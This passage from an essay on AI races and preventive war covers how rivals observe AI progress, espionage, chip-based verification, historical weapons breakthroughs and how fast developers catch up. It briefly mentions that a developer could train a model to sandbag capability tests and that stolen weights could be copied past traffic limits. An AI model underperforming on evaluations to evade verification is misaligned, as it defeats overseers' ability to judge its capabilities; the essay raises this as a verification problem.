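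States may also hide that a programme has succeeded. Neither model allows for this, because in both, everyone knows the balance of power once it has changed. In Bas and Coe's example, attacking a follower that lacks the technology is worth 8 to the leader in total. Attacking one that has secretly acquired it would be worth only 4, when a settlement could have given the leader up to 6. A secret success therefore cannot deter the leader from an attack it would regret. But secrecy gives the state time to turn its breakthrough into something usable before anyone reacts, which is especially valuable if the exploitation time is long.

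A state cannot settle these doubts by announcing that its programme is going slowly, since it would say so whether or not it was true. Bas and Coe point out that a state whose progress really is slow may want to prove it by admitting inspectors, so that its rival doesn't attack out of ignorance. A state that is nearly finished has good reason to keep them out. A refusal might then look like evidence of progress, although Saddam's case shows that it can have other causes.

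### What rivals can see of an AI project

Companies advertise their AI models and compete openly for customers, so rivals know that the major AI programmes exist. A secret investment in Debs and Monteiro's sense would be a particular step, such as training a model at an undeclared site or handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. Much of what a rival needs to know is therefore how far a programme has progressed and whether it has succeeded, which is harder to see than whether it exists.

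Chips, data centres and electricity use are relatively easy to observe. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, for example, said DeepSeek's low-cost model of January 2025 had surprised them. An algorithmic advance may consist of some code and the knowledge of a few researchers. An unreleased model can run on the same chips as a company's public products, so a satellite photograph of the building would not reveal it.

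Observers can see a breakthrough where there is none or miss a real one. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. Debs and Monteiro's model includes missed breakthroughs but not false alarms, so it may understate the number of mistaken attacks. Treating weaker signs as evidence would reduce misses but increase false alarms, as in Schelling's warning systems.

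A state that wants to keep an advance secret can sometimes choose a way of pursuing it that is harder to detect. Suppose a rival would notice a huge new data centre 95 per cent of the time, but an algorithmic project only 30 per cent of the time. If both would work, the state will choose the algorithmic project, so deterrence depends on the 30 per cent chance of detection. However, many algorithmic ideas need large experiments before they are useful, which gives the rival another chance to notice, though it may struggle to tell an experiment from ordinary commercial computing.

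### Whether espionage can fill the gap

These problems are especially serious for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A state could miss a bid until it is too late to sabotage it, or start a conflict over a bid that does not exist. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that states cannot monitor them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists "threshold observability" among the limits of comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

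Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come and go before intelligence agencies understand it. Agencies would also have to watch many places, including at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models. Chinese companies reveal something about their abilities by releasing many open models, but Arnold thinks their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. If so, China would have the higher ps in Debs and Monteiro's terms, and the United States would have more reason to distrust a report that found no sign of a breakthrough.

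Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that espionage can provide much of the missing information. They argue that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for well-resourced states to penetrate, and that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They think most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whatever states decide about sabotage, and that formal verification could eventually supplement espionage.

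Spies can, in principle, discover all three kinds of secret. A source inside a laboratory might report the results of an experiment that leaves no trace outside the building. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on laboratories staying insecure, and companies have strong reasons to protect their work from thieves and competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but such hardening is difficult to separate from ordinary security because the same guards keep out both saboteurs and spies.

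A spy who can read a laboratory's results can often copy its methods, so efforts to monitor a leader may also shorten the follow-on lag. That could reassure the follower but alarm the leader, which might think its breakthrough is being stolen. Arnold warns that states would find it hard to tell monitoring from industrial espionage, and that a state fearing sabotage would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress. Even a state whose spies correctly report that its rival is far behind may therefore wonder whether the rival planted the evidence.

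Hendrycks and Khoja are right that these dangers don't come from MAIM alone. But sabotaging projects before they finish requires better information than retaliating after an attack, because the victim of an attack at least knows it has happened.

### Which secret each verification measure would reveal

Verification would let states show what they are doing without relying on each other's spies. The main proposals reveal different things:

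| Measure | That a project exists | How far it has come | That it has succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Yes, apart from hidden chips | Roughly, from its size | No |
| Guarantees built into chips | Yes, on chips that have them | Computing used, but not new ideas | Partly, through tests |
| Inspections of sites | Yes, at sites open to inspectors | Only with access to research | Only with access to models |
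| Evaluators inside developers | Not projects elsewhere | Yes, with enough access | Usually, for the models they test |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor between the chip and the outside world. This processor can see what goes in and out of the chip and sign statements about the chip's work. Statements from many chips can be combined into a single claim, for example that training a model took less than a given amount of computing. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys that make the statements trustworthy.

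If a state can prove that its project is still below a set level of progress, without revealing how far below, its rival has a reason to wait but doesn't learn when the project will be finished. When the state can no longer prove this, the rival knows that something has changed. The level has to be low enough that both sides can respond before the project succeeds, because if it were just short of completion, the rival would learn exactly when to attack.

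Limits on computing also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their model, the same amount of computing does nine times as much after two years. Petrie and colleagues suggest also verifying the results of capability tests, without revealing the model. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, a problem they consider very difficult and still unsolved. Listing every dangerous capability in advance is also hard, so a model could pass all the tests and still have one that nobody thought to look for.

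Rival states would have to trust the devices too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two opposing blocs could each supply a processor for the same chip, which would lock if the processors disagreed. Each could also build one of several nested enclosures. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies searched for hidden stockpiles.

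Aarne and Petrie propose, as one of several checks, taking apart and examining a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this check alone would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 5,000 devices the chance would be 99 per cent, but with 100 it would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing preparations for a large secret training run than at stopping a theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

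Inspectors could check whether a declared data centre contains the chips its owner claims, or search a suspicious site for chips. To judge a project's progress, they would also need to examine code, experiments and unreleased models, and the inspected state may regard this access as giving up its secrets. Registers and building inspections are therefore better suited to exposing a hidden project than to detecting a breakthrough in a known one.

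Evaluators who work inside a developer may learn of a breakthrough long before anyone outside does, if they can test unreleased models and follow the research. However, they cannot discover a secret project at another site, and their reports help only if a foreign government believes them. A rival might not trust evaluators chosen by the developer or its government, and the developer might not trust evaluators sent by the rival. One compromise would be a mixed team that reports only whether the developer has crossed an agreed line. This would reveal less about timing than regular progress reports, because it would not show how close the developer was to the line.

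### The risk of a sprint near the finish

Even perfect verification may fail to prevent a dangerous rush at the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI, assuming that the winner takes almost everything and that an unsafe system would harm both equally. Good monitoring helps early on, because a state that knows its rival is years from finishing can take its time over safety. But if the slower state learns that its rival is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own, which Tan calls "breakout" instability.

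A made-up example shows why the slower state might do this. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would do 100 in damage to each side. A state with no rival deploys once the prize is worth 37.5, which covers the cost and its own expected loss. In a race where the loser gets nothing, a state deploys once the prize is worth 12.5. It ignores the possible catastrophe because it would suffer just as much if its rival's system failed. If the prize is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, each state would deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody deployed.

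Tan's payoff equations contain no term for what each side knows, so the claim about a final sprint extends the model informally. A sprint also requires the slower state to have a system it can deploy, even an unsafe one. A state near parity might have one, but a state far behind would not, and would have to choose between sabotage, attack and acceptance. Secrecy doesn't prevent sprints either, because a state that can't see its rival's progress may always fear that the finish is close and cut corners on safety throughout the race. Verification may therefore concentrate the danger at the end of the race rather than create it.

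Tan proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the prize would raise the point of deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, a level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two states taken together, even counting the harm to both. The same hardware might provide one way of sharing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place its model on secure chips in another state. That state could then use the model privately but could not copy or modify it, and the leader could not withdraw it.

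This would give the other state a lasting share of what the leader had already built, but not of the leader's next model. The leader would still have to be willing to share that one, and by then it might be much stronger.

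## What happened after earlier weapons breakthroughs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union to keep that monopoly. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, by contrast, Māori tribes that had muskets attacked tribes that had none. The theory of preventive war can account for both results, so whether a breakthrough leads to an attack depends heavily on the details of each case.

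| Breakthrough | The rivals beforehand | What was secret | Follow-on lag | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muskets in New Zealand, early 1800s | Tribes with similar hand weapons | Very little | Years, depending on where traders landed | Tribes with muskets attacked tribes without |
| HMS Dreadnought, 1906 | Britain well ahead of Germany at sea | Some details of the design | Just under 3 years | Faster naval race |
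| Atomic bomb, 1945 | America richer, Soviet army stronger in Europe | Soviet progress | 4 years | No attack |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Both had atomic bombs, America many more | The design | 9 months for a partial match, 3 years for a full one | No attack |
| Nuclear programmes in the Middle East, 1967 | Israel closer to a bomb than Egypt | How close Israel was | Egypt never built one | Israel attacked Egypt |

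### A monopoly with very few bombs

How equal the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1945 depends on the measure. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the crises of those years, rates the conventional balance as roughly even. The United States was much richer and had the better navy and air force, but the Soviet Union had about twice as many people under arms in 1948. In Europe the Soviet advantage was overwhelming. The Soviet Union had some 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and far more at home, while the Western allies could muster about ten. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent in about six months.

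They counted on the atomic bomb to make up for this, but the United States had only 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. The available teams could finish two a day, so preparing all 50 bombs in the 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres), too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

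In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. The United States then had at most nine. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes how grim Truman looked when he later learned the true state of the stockpile. Planners at the time thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs.

Even 400 might not have been enough. David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes a May 1949 report in which a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. That December, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a war plan in which the Western allies would lose most of Western Europe, bomb the Soviet Union from a distance, and then fight their way back in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

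The exploitation time was therefore longer than the follow-on lag, at least for a knockout blow. The American stockpile did not pass 400 bombs until about 1951, two years after the first Soviet test. But the Soviet Union had only 25 bombs in 1951. Measured by number of bombs, the American advantage was larger after the monopoly ended than during most of it.

The monopoly also brought less leverage than one might expect. Stalin gave way in several places where the West resisted, such as when he withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped a request for an occupation zone in Japan. But in June 1948, still without a bomb, he cut the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union accepted defeat once the Americans had found a way round the blockade. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*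 attributes Soviet caution partly to fear of American bombs, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that this fear affected decisions about Berlin. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any concession would invite more pressure.

### Guessing when the monopoly would end

American officials knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but had little idea how far it had got. In the autumn of 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave estimates ranging from 5 to 20 years. Some physicists came closer. Leo Szilard said six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five, counting from 1946.

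The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse guesses about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Groves knew, as few others did, that he controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But hardly anyone had prospected for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful. He also underestimated how hard Stalin could drive a ruined economy.

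*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949.

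CIA analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds about the Soviet nuclear programme. A factory at Bitterfeld in East Germany was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Only a nuclear programme could have used so much calcium of that purity, and the quantity implied far more uranium than the CIA believed the Soviet Union had. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly.

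The first Soviet atomic test came 20 months after the target date that the Soviet government had set in 1946, but still years before most Americans expected it. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued afterwards that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, though the National Security Archive notes that not everyone in Congress accepted this. His claim is roughly true of the CIA's estimate of the earliest possible date, but its estimate of the most probable date was off by nearly four years.

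The Soviet Union had several well-placed agents in the Manhattan Project, while the United States had none on Soviet territory. Soviet scientists also had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Even so, their crash programme, which began in August 1945, took four years, compared with about three and a half for the Manhattan Project. Gordin adds that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Americans did.

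The Soviet government said nothing about its test because it feared the news would provoke an attack before it had built up a stockpile. Bas and Coe say that it had delayed the test until it had enough material for more bombs. That is hard to reconcile with Holloway's dates, which come from Soviet records. By his account, the Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December.

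For two months after its first test, the Soviet Union had shown that it could make an atomic bomb but had none left. Truman announced the test on 23 September, in the middle of this period. With perfect information and forces ready, the United States could have attacked then without risking atomic retaliation, but it had neither.

### Why the United States held back

Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both raised the idea of preventive war, and senior officials in the Truman administration seriously considered it. Gentile, writing on American strategy after 1945, finds that leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a strong American ideal.

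Bas and Coe suggest that officials waited partly because they thought they had time. If the Soviet bomb was due in 1953, they could put off both the war and the expense of preparing for it. In the earlier numerical example, a leader attacks only when the chance of a bomb in the coming year passes 11 per cent. If officials put the chance of a Soviet bomb in 1949 at 3 per cent, waiting another year would have been sensible, and the Americans were unlucky. Their belief that they had time would also explain why many officials called for a massive military build-up only after the Soviet test.

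The more usual explanation is that the losses from a war would have been too great. The United States had sent most of its army home, could not protect Western Europe, had too few bombs for the long list of Soviet targets, and lacked the intelligence for a narrower strike on the Soviet nuclear programme. Bas and Coe reply that the United States could have rearmed between 1946 and 1948, since it did so in only two years from 1950.

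An earlier American build-up would have faced political and technical obstacles. Holloway writes that the call for a build-up looked unrealistic in April 1950 and gained force only when the Korean War broke out in June. The defence budget then tripled by 1953. To build up earlier, Truman would have had to ask for a similar increase in peacetime, just after a world war. Money alone would not have produced bombs quickly either, because technical problems threatened for a time to shut down at least part of the Hanford reactor, which made the plutonium.

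*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a historical review on a US defence department site, gives most weight to moral aversion to starting a war. The objection was more to striking first than to the bomb itself. In September 1948 Truman approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons, and told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to use them but would if necessary. This moral motive is hard to separate from political concerns, since officials doubted that the public would support an unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians.

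Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot settle which explanation is right, but events after 1949 provide a little evidence. In 1950 a government policy paper, NSC 68, warned that in four or five years Soviet forces could launch a surprise nuclear attack on American territory. The United States therefore faced another dangerous shift in power, but this time it had hundreds of bombs and a rapidly growing army. Some senior officers thought preventive war was a realistic option. Neither Truman nor Eisenhower chose it, and Eisenhower told reporters in 1954 that there were moral, political and all sorts of other reasons against it.

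The United States still held back from war after 1949, when it knew the Soviet Union had the bomb. Its earlier belief that a Soviet bomb was years away probably made it easier to wait and to put off preparing for a war, but it would most likely have held back anyway. The comparison between the two periods is imperfect, because after 1949 the Soviet Union could retaliate with at least a few atomic bombs, which made a war more damaging.

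### The hydrogen bomb

The loss of its atomic monopoly led the United States to work harder on a much more powerful weapon. In January 1950 Truman announced that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite thermonuclear fuel. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, released the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, more than 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

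The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, which surprised Washington again. In November 1955 it tested one that used the same basic principles as the American device. The Soviet Union therefore lagged the United States by nine months or three years, depending on which test counts as matching the breakthrough.

The United States and the Soviet Union were closer to parity than they had been in 1945, since both already had atomic bombs, but they were still far from equal. Between 1950 and 1962 the American stockpile grew from 369 weapons to over 27,000, and the Soviet stockpile from a handful to about 3,300. The United States also had many more long-range bombers, and it had bases near the Soviet Union, which had none near the United States.

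The Americans could not have used their lead at once. The 1952 device weighed around 80 tons, too much for any aircraft to carry. In the spring of 1954, after the first Soviet hydrogen explosion, they tested designs that an aircraft could carry.

The hydrogen bomb also made war much more destructive for both sides, while changing the leading state's chance of victory much less. Churchill wrote to Eisenhower in 1954 that four or five of the new bombs would kill several million people in London. In terms of Bas and Coe's model, the breakthrough therefore gave the leading state little reason to attack. Soviet and Western leaders each left the 1955 Geneva summit convinced that the others did not want a nuclear war either.

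Eisenhower did try to use American superiority. In March 1955, when China was threatening small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, he made clear that he was willing to defend them with nuclear weapons. Holloway thinks he was not bluffing. But China had no nuclear weapons of its own, and the threat rested on the whole American arsenal rather than on the hydrogen bomb in particular. His administration had also hinted at using nuclear weapons during the Korean War. Eisenhower later credited those hints with bringing about the 1953 armistice, but Holloway considers Stalin's death more important.

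The peace of the 1950s was not very stable in Schelling's sense. Each side could have destroyed many of the other's nuclear forces by striking first, and each feared that the other would. Holloway thinks neither struck partly because warning of an attack was too unreliable to act on, and partly because neither side believed it could escape retaliation altogether. It also helped that leaders on both sides knew their counterparts regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe.

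### HMS Dreadnought

A breakthrough sometimes reduces the lead of the country that makes it. The British battleship HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its turbine engines made it faster than any of them. It made much of Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world, look out of date.

Suppose Britain has 40 old battleships, Germany has 20, and one new ship is worth three old ones. If each country builds ten more ships of the old type, Britain's 2-to-1 lead shrinks to about 1.7 to 1 (50 ships against 30). If each builds ten of the new type instead, it shrinks to 1.4 to 1 (the equivalent of 70 old ships against 50). The better the new ship, the less the existing fleets matter and the more the balance depends on who builds faster.

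Britain had a good reason to go ahead anyway, because holding back would probably just have let another navy go first. The US Congress had authorised two battleships of the same general kind in 1905, and Japan was already building a ship that its designers had meant to arm in the same way.

One ship could not win a war, and copying a ship takes years even when everyone can see it. The first German dreadnought entered service in October 1909, just under three years after the British one. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that the bigger ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, and it did not finish until 1914. Britain used the time to build more ships. When war came that year, it had roughly three dreadnoughts and battlecruisers for every two German ones, mostly because it had more shipyards and was willing to pay.

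Secrecy made the race worse. In 1909 British politicians feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction, and Parliament paid for eight large ships in a single year. The fear turned out to be exaggerated. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy and the main champion of the Dreadnought, also suggested a preventive attack to King Edward VII. He wanted to destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, but the king thought he was mad.

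The Dreadnought was only one cause of the naval race. Germany had already committed itself to a large fleet in laws of 1898 and 1900. The Dreadnought made that fleet more expensive to build, but also gave Germany a better chance of catching up with Britain.

### Two wars that expected diffusion may have caused

Before muskets arrived in New Zealand, Māori tribes fought each other only occasionally, usually close to home, for short periods in the summer, and often with few deaths. The Musket Wars were total wars, in which whole tribes fled, died or became slaves. Bas and Coe attribute them to the prospect of muskets spreading to other tribes, which the northern tribes could not prevent because nobody knew where the next European ship would land.

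Raiding had also become easier. Muskets let attackers kill from a distance, and potatoes, which had come with the European trade, could feed a war party on a long expedition. Māori custom also required a tribe to repay past injuries, so tribes had older reasons to attack. Evidence that tribes chose to attack the neighbours who were about to get muskets would better support the preventive explanation, but Bas and Coe rely on the general timing.

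Having muskets first did not guarantee victory. In 1807 or 1808 the Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, took a few into battle and lost to an enemy with traditional weapons. Their major campaigns began in 1821, after their chief Hongi Hika had acquired several hundred. As with the atomic bomb, the leader needed years to turn a handful of new weapons into a usable force, but the Ngāpuhi did so before their southern neighbours had caught up.

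The Six-Day War of June 1967 is a weaker case. Bas and Coe rely on several recent histories for their claim that Israel attacked partly to protect its nuclear programme. In one, Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that the Soviet Union wanted to stop the programme, flew reconnaissance missions over Israel's nuclear sites, and fed Egypt false information to provoke a crisis.

Other historians, including Roland Popp and Guy Laron, disagree, and Bas and Coe say they are exploring one side's logic rather than judging the dispute. There were many other reasons for war. In the weeks before it, Egypt had expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. The model also predicts that Egypt, which was falling behind, would attack, but the attack came from Israel. The war supports the model only if Israel expected Egypt to strike its programme and attacked partly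 for that reason.

Later events fit the model better. Once Israel had nuclear weapons, it did not seriously consider attacking Egypt to preserve its monopoly. Egypt signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and stopped trying to build a bomb. Even if it had continued, its poor finances and lack of foreign help would have made success unlikely for a long time.

Neither the Māori nor the Israelis and Egyptians invented the technology in question. Bas and Coe conclude that competition between major powers can cause wars elsewhere, as their weapons spread to smaller rivals who have seen what those weapons can do. On this view, a breakthrough that two great powers handle peacefully may still destabilise a region neither was considering.

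### How much five cases can show

Writers pick famous cases, and a breakthrough that led to war, or nearly did, is more likely to become famous. Suppose 5 of 100 breakthroughs lead to war, and scholars write about all 5 but only 10 of the 95 that end peacefully. Anyone reading their work would think that a third of breakthroughs lead to war. Bas and Coe chose the Musket Wars and the Six-Day War to illustrate their model, so these cases can show that the model is plausible but are a poor test of it.

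The peaceful cases do not prove much either. If each breakthrough carried a 30 per cent chance of preventive war, three in a row would still pass peacefully about a third of the time. The atomic and hydrogen bombs are also hardly independent cases, since they involved the same two countries within a decade, and many of the officials who dealt with the second had formed their habits while dealing with the first.

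All five cases concern weapons, whereas AI also has many civilian uses. A government could develop the atomic bomb in a separate, secret organisation and keep the bombs under guard. A state that gets ahead in AI will probably want its businesses to use it, which gives rivals more chances to copy it. Manufacturing also caused much of the delay in every case. The Americans were short of bombs and the Ngāpuhi were short of muskets, but a developer can copy a finished AI model in minutes and needs only enough chips to run it. The older pattern should still hold where AI needs new hardware, but in cyber operations a lead of a few months could matter more than a four-year lead did in atomic bombs.

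It was also much clearer what the Soviet Union had to do to catch up. Gordin stresses that American forecasters had to watch only one adversary and predict one technology, which they already fully understood, yet nearly all of them got the date wrong. One reason was that they meant different things by having a bomb, such as knowing the physics, testing a device, or owning a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. An atomic test, at least, was hard to hide or dispute. People trying to predict artificial general intelligence face many competing developers with secrets of their own, and have not agreed on what they are predicting.

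## How fast rivals follow a breakthrough in AI

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, whereas AI developers usually match each other within months and sometimes within weeks. The lag depends heavily on which rival is catching up and what counts as catching up, so even a single well-known case has several possible lags.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. Unlike earlier chatbots, which started answering at once, o1 first wrote out a long chain of reasoning in which it could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, and that the results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. It did not publish the details, and it showed users only a summary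 of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost, open-weight model that reasoned in much the same way as o1, and published a paper on how to train such a model. DeepSeek gave R1 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct attempts. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

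*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which tracks scores on the WeirdML benchmark, puts R1 four months behind the preview of o1. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Measured from the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, R1's lag was only about a month. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2 and the full o1 scores 142.7. If only the updated R1 counts as a match for the full o1, the lag was five months.

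People also disagree about how DeepSeek did it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper that it had not trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, though its base model had been trained on web pages that included text written by other AI models. OpenAI had hidden that reasoning, so it would have been hard to copy in any case. Alibaba and Google released reasoning models before the end of 2024, so several companies were probably close to the idea when o1 came out.

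### Discovery, publication and staff

Rivals can learn from an announcement that something works, even if it gives no details. Suppose a company has five ideas for improving its models, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. Testing them one at a time, it will need nine months on average to find the right one, if it doesn't give up first. A competitor's announcement that points to the right idea cuts this to three. A leader can prevent that only by hiding the result as well as the method, which is difficult for a company that wants customers.

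Publication saves rivals more work because it explains the method, but papers tend to leave out failed experiments, data preparation and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together. The leading American developers also publish much less about training than they did a few years ago, so followers now learn more from companies that still describe their methods, such as DeepSeek.

Researchers know much of what the papers leave out, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Meta hired many researchers from OpenAI and other competitors in the summer of 2025, after a disappointing release that spring. The following April it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, less than 3 points below the GPT-5.4 Pro model that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Meta also had plenty of money and chips, so the hires don't fully explain the result, and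 even with them it needed about nine months. Departing employees are not allowed to take code or documents with them, but California does not enforce clauses that ban them from joining a competitor. Moves between rival states are harder, since governments can restrict visas and decide who works on sensitive projects.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with the chips to run the model can match it immediately. The developer cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Leaders rarely release their best models this way, and the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly come from Chinese companies a few months behind them. A state with enough chips therefore need not be much further behind the leaders than these models are, even if it has no good researchers of its own.

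### Distillation and theft

DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, R1. It trained several much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and these smaller models became far better at mathematics.

American developers say that others distil their models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

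Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models, so they could have made a real difference. But we can't tell from that number how much the Chinese models improved, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the success of another Chinese developer, Z.ai: the company is very good at its work. A research group at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT. A company with that much experience may match an American company's result without copying it, but an observer who saw only the two release dates would probably assume it had copied.

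Distillation requires a good base model, and the follower can learn only from the other model's visible outputs. A developer can slow distillation by hiding its model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, or stop it by not selling access at all.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama models online about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. A thief who steals the methods instead still has to train a model, but also learns how to make the next one, which the weights don't show.

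The size of a model's file gives its developer a little protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, copying it would take 93 days, which leaves much more time to notice the theft. An employee who copied the model onto a hard drive would avoid the limit.

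### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

The average lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Because the index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This generous test may count Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that scores 148.2, as level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier and scores 150.0. Under a stricter test that requires the open-weight model to score higher,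 Kimi K2.5 does not match GPT-5, and the average lag rises to six months.

The difference in scores also supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models at attacking computer systems. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, where a model must work through a whole network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven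 months before it. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if rivals lag by 4 to 7 months, the leading models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as their rivals' models can.

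Others tested GLM-5.2 too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and got a shorter lag. One model can therefore be anywhere from about three to seven months behind:

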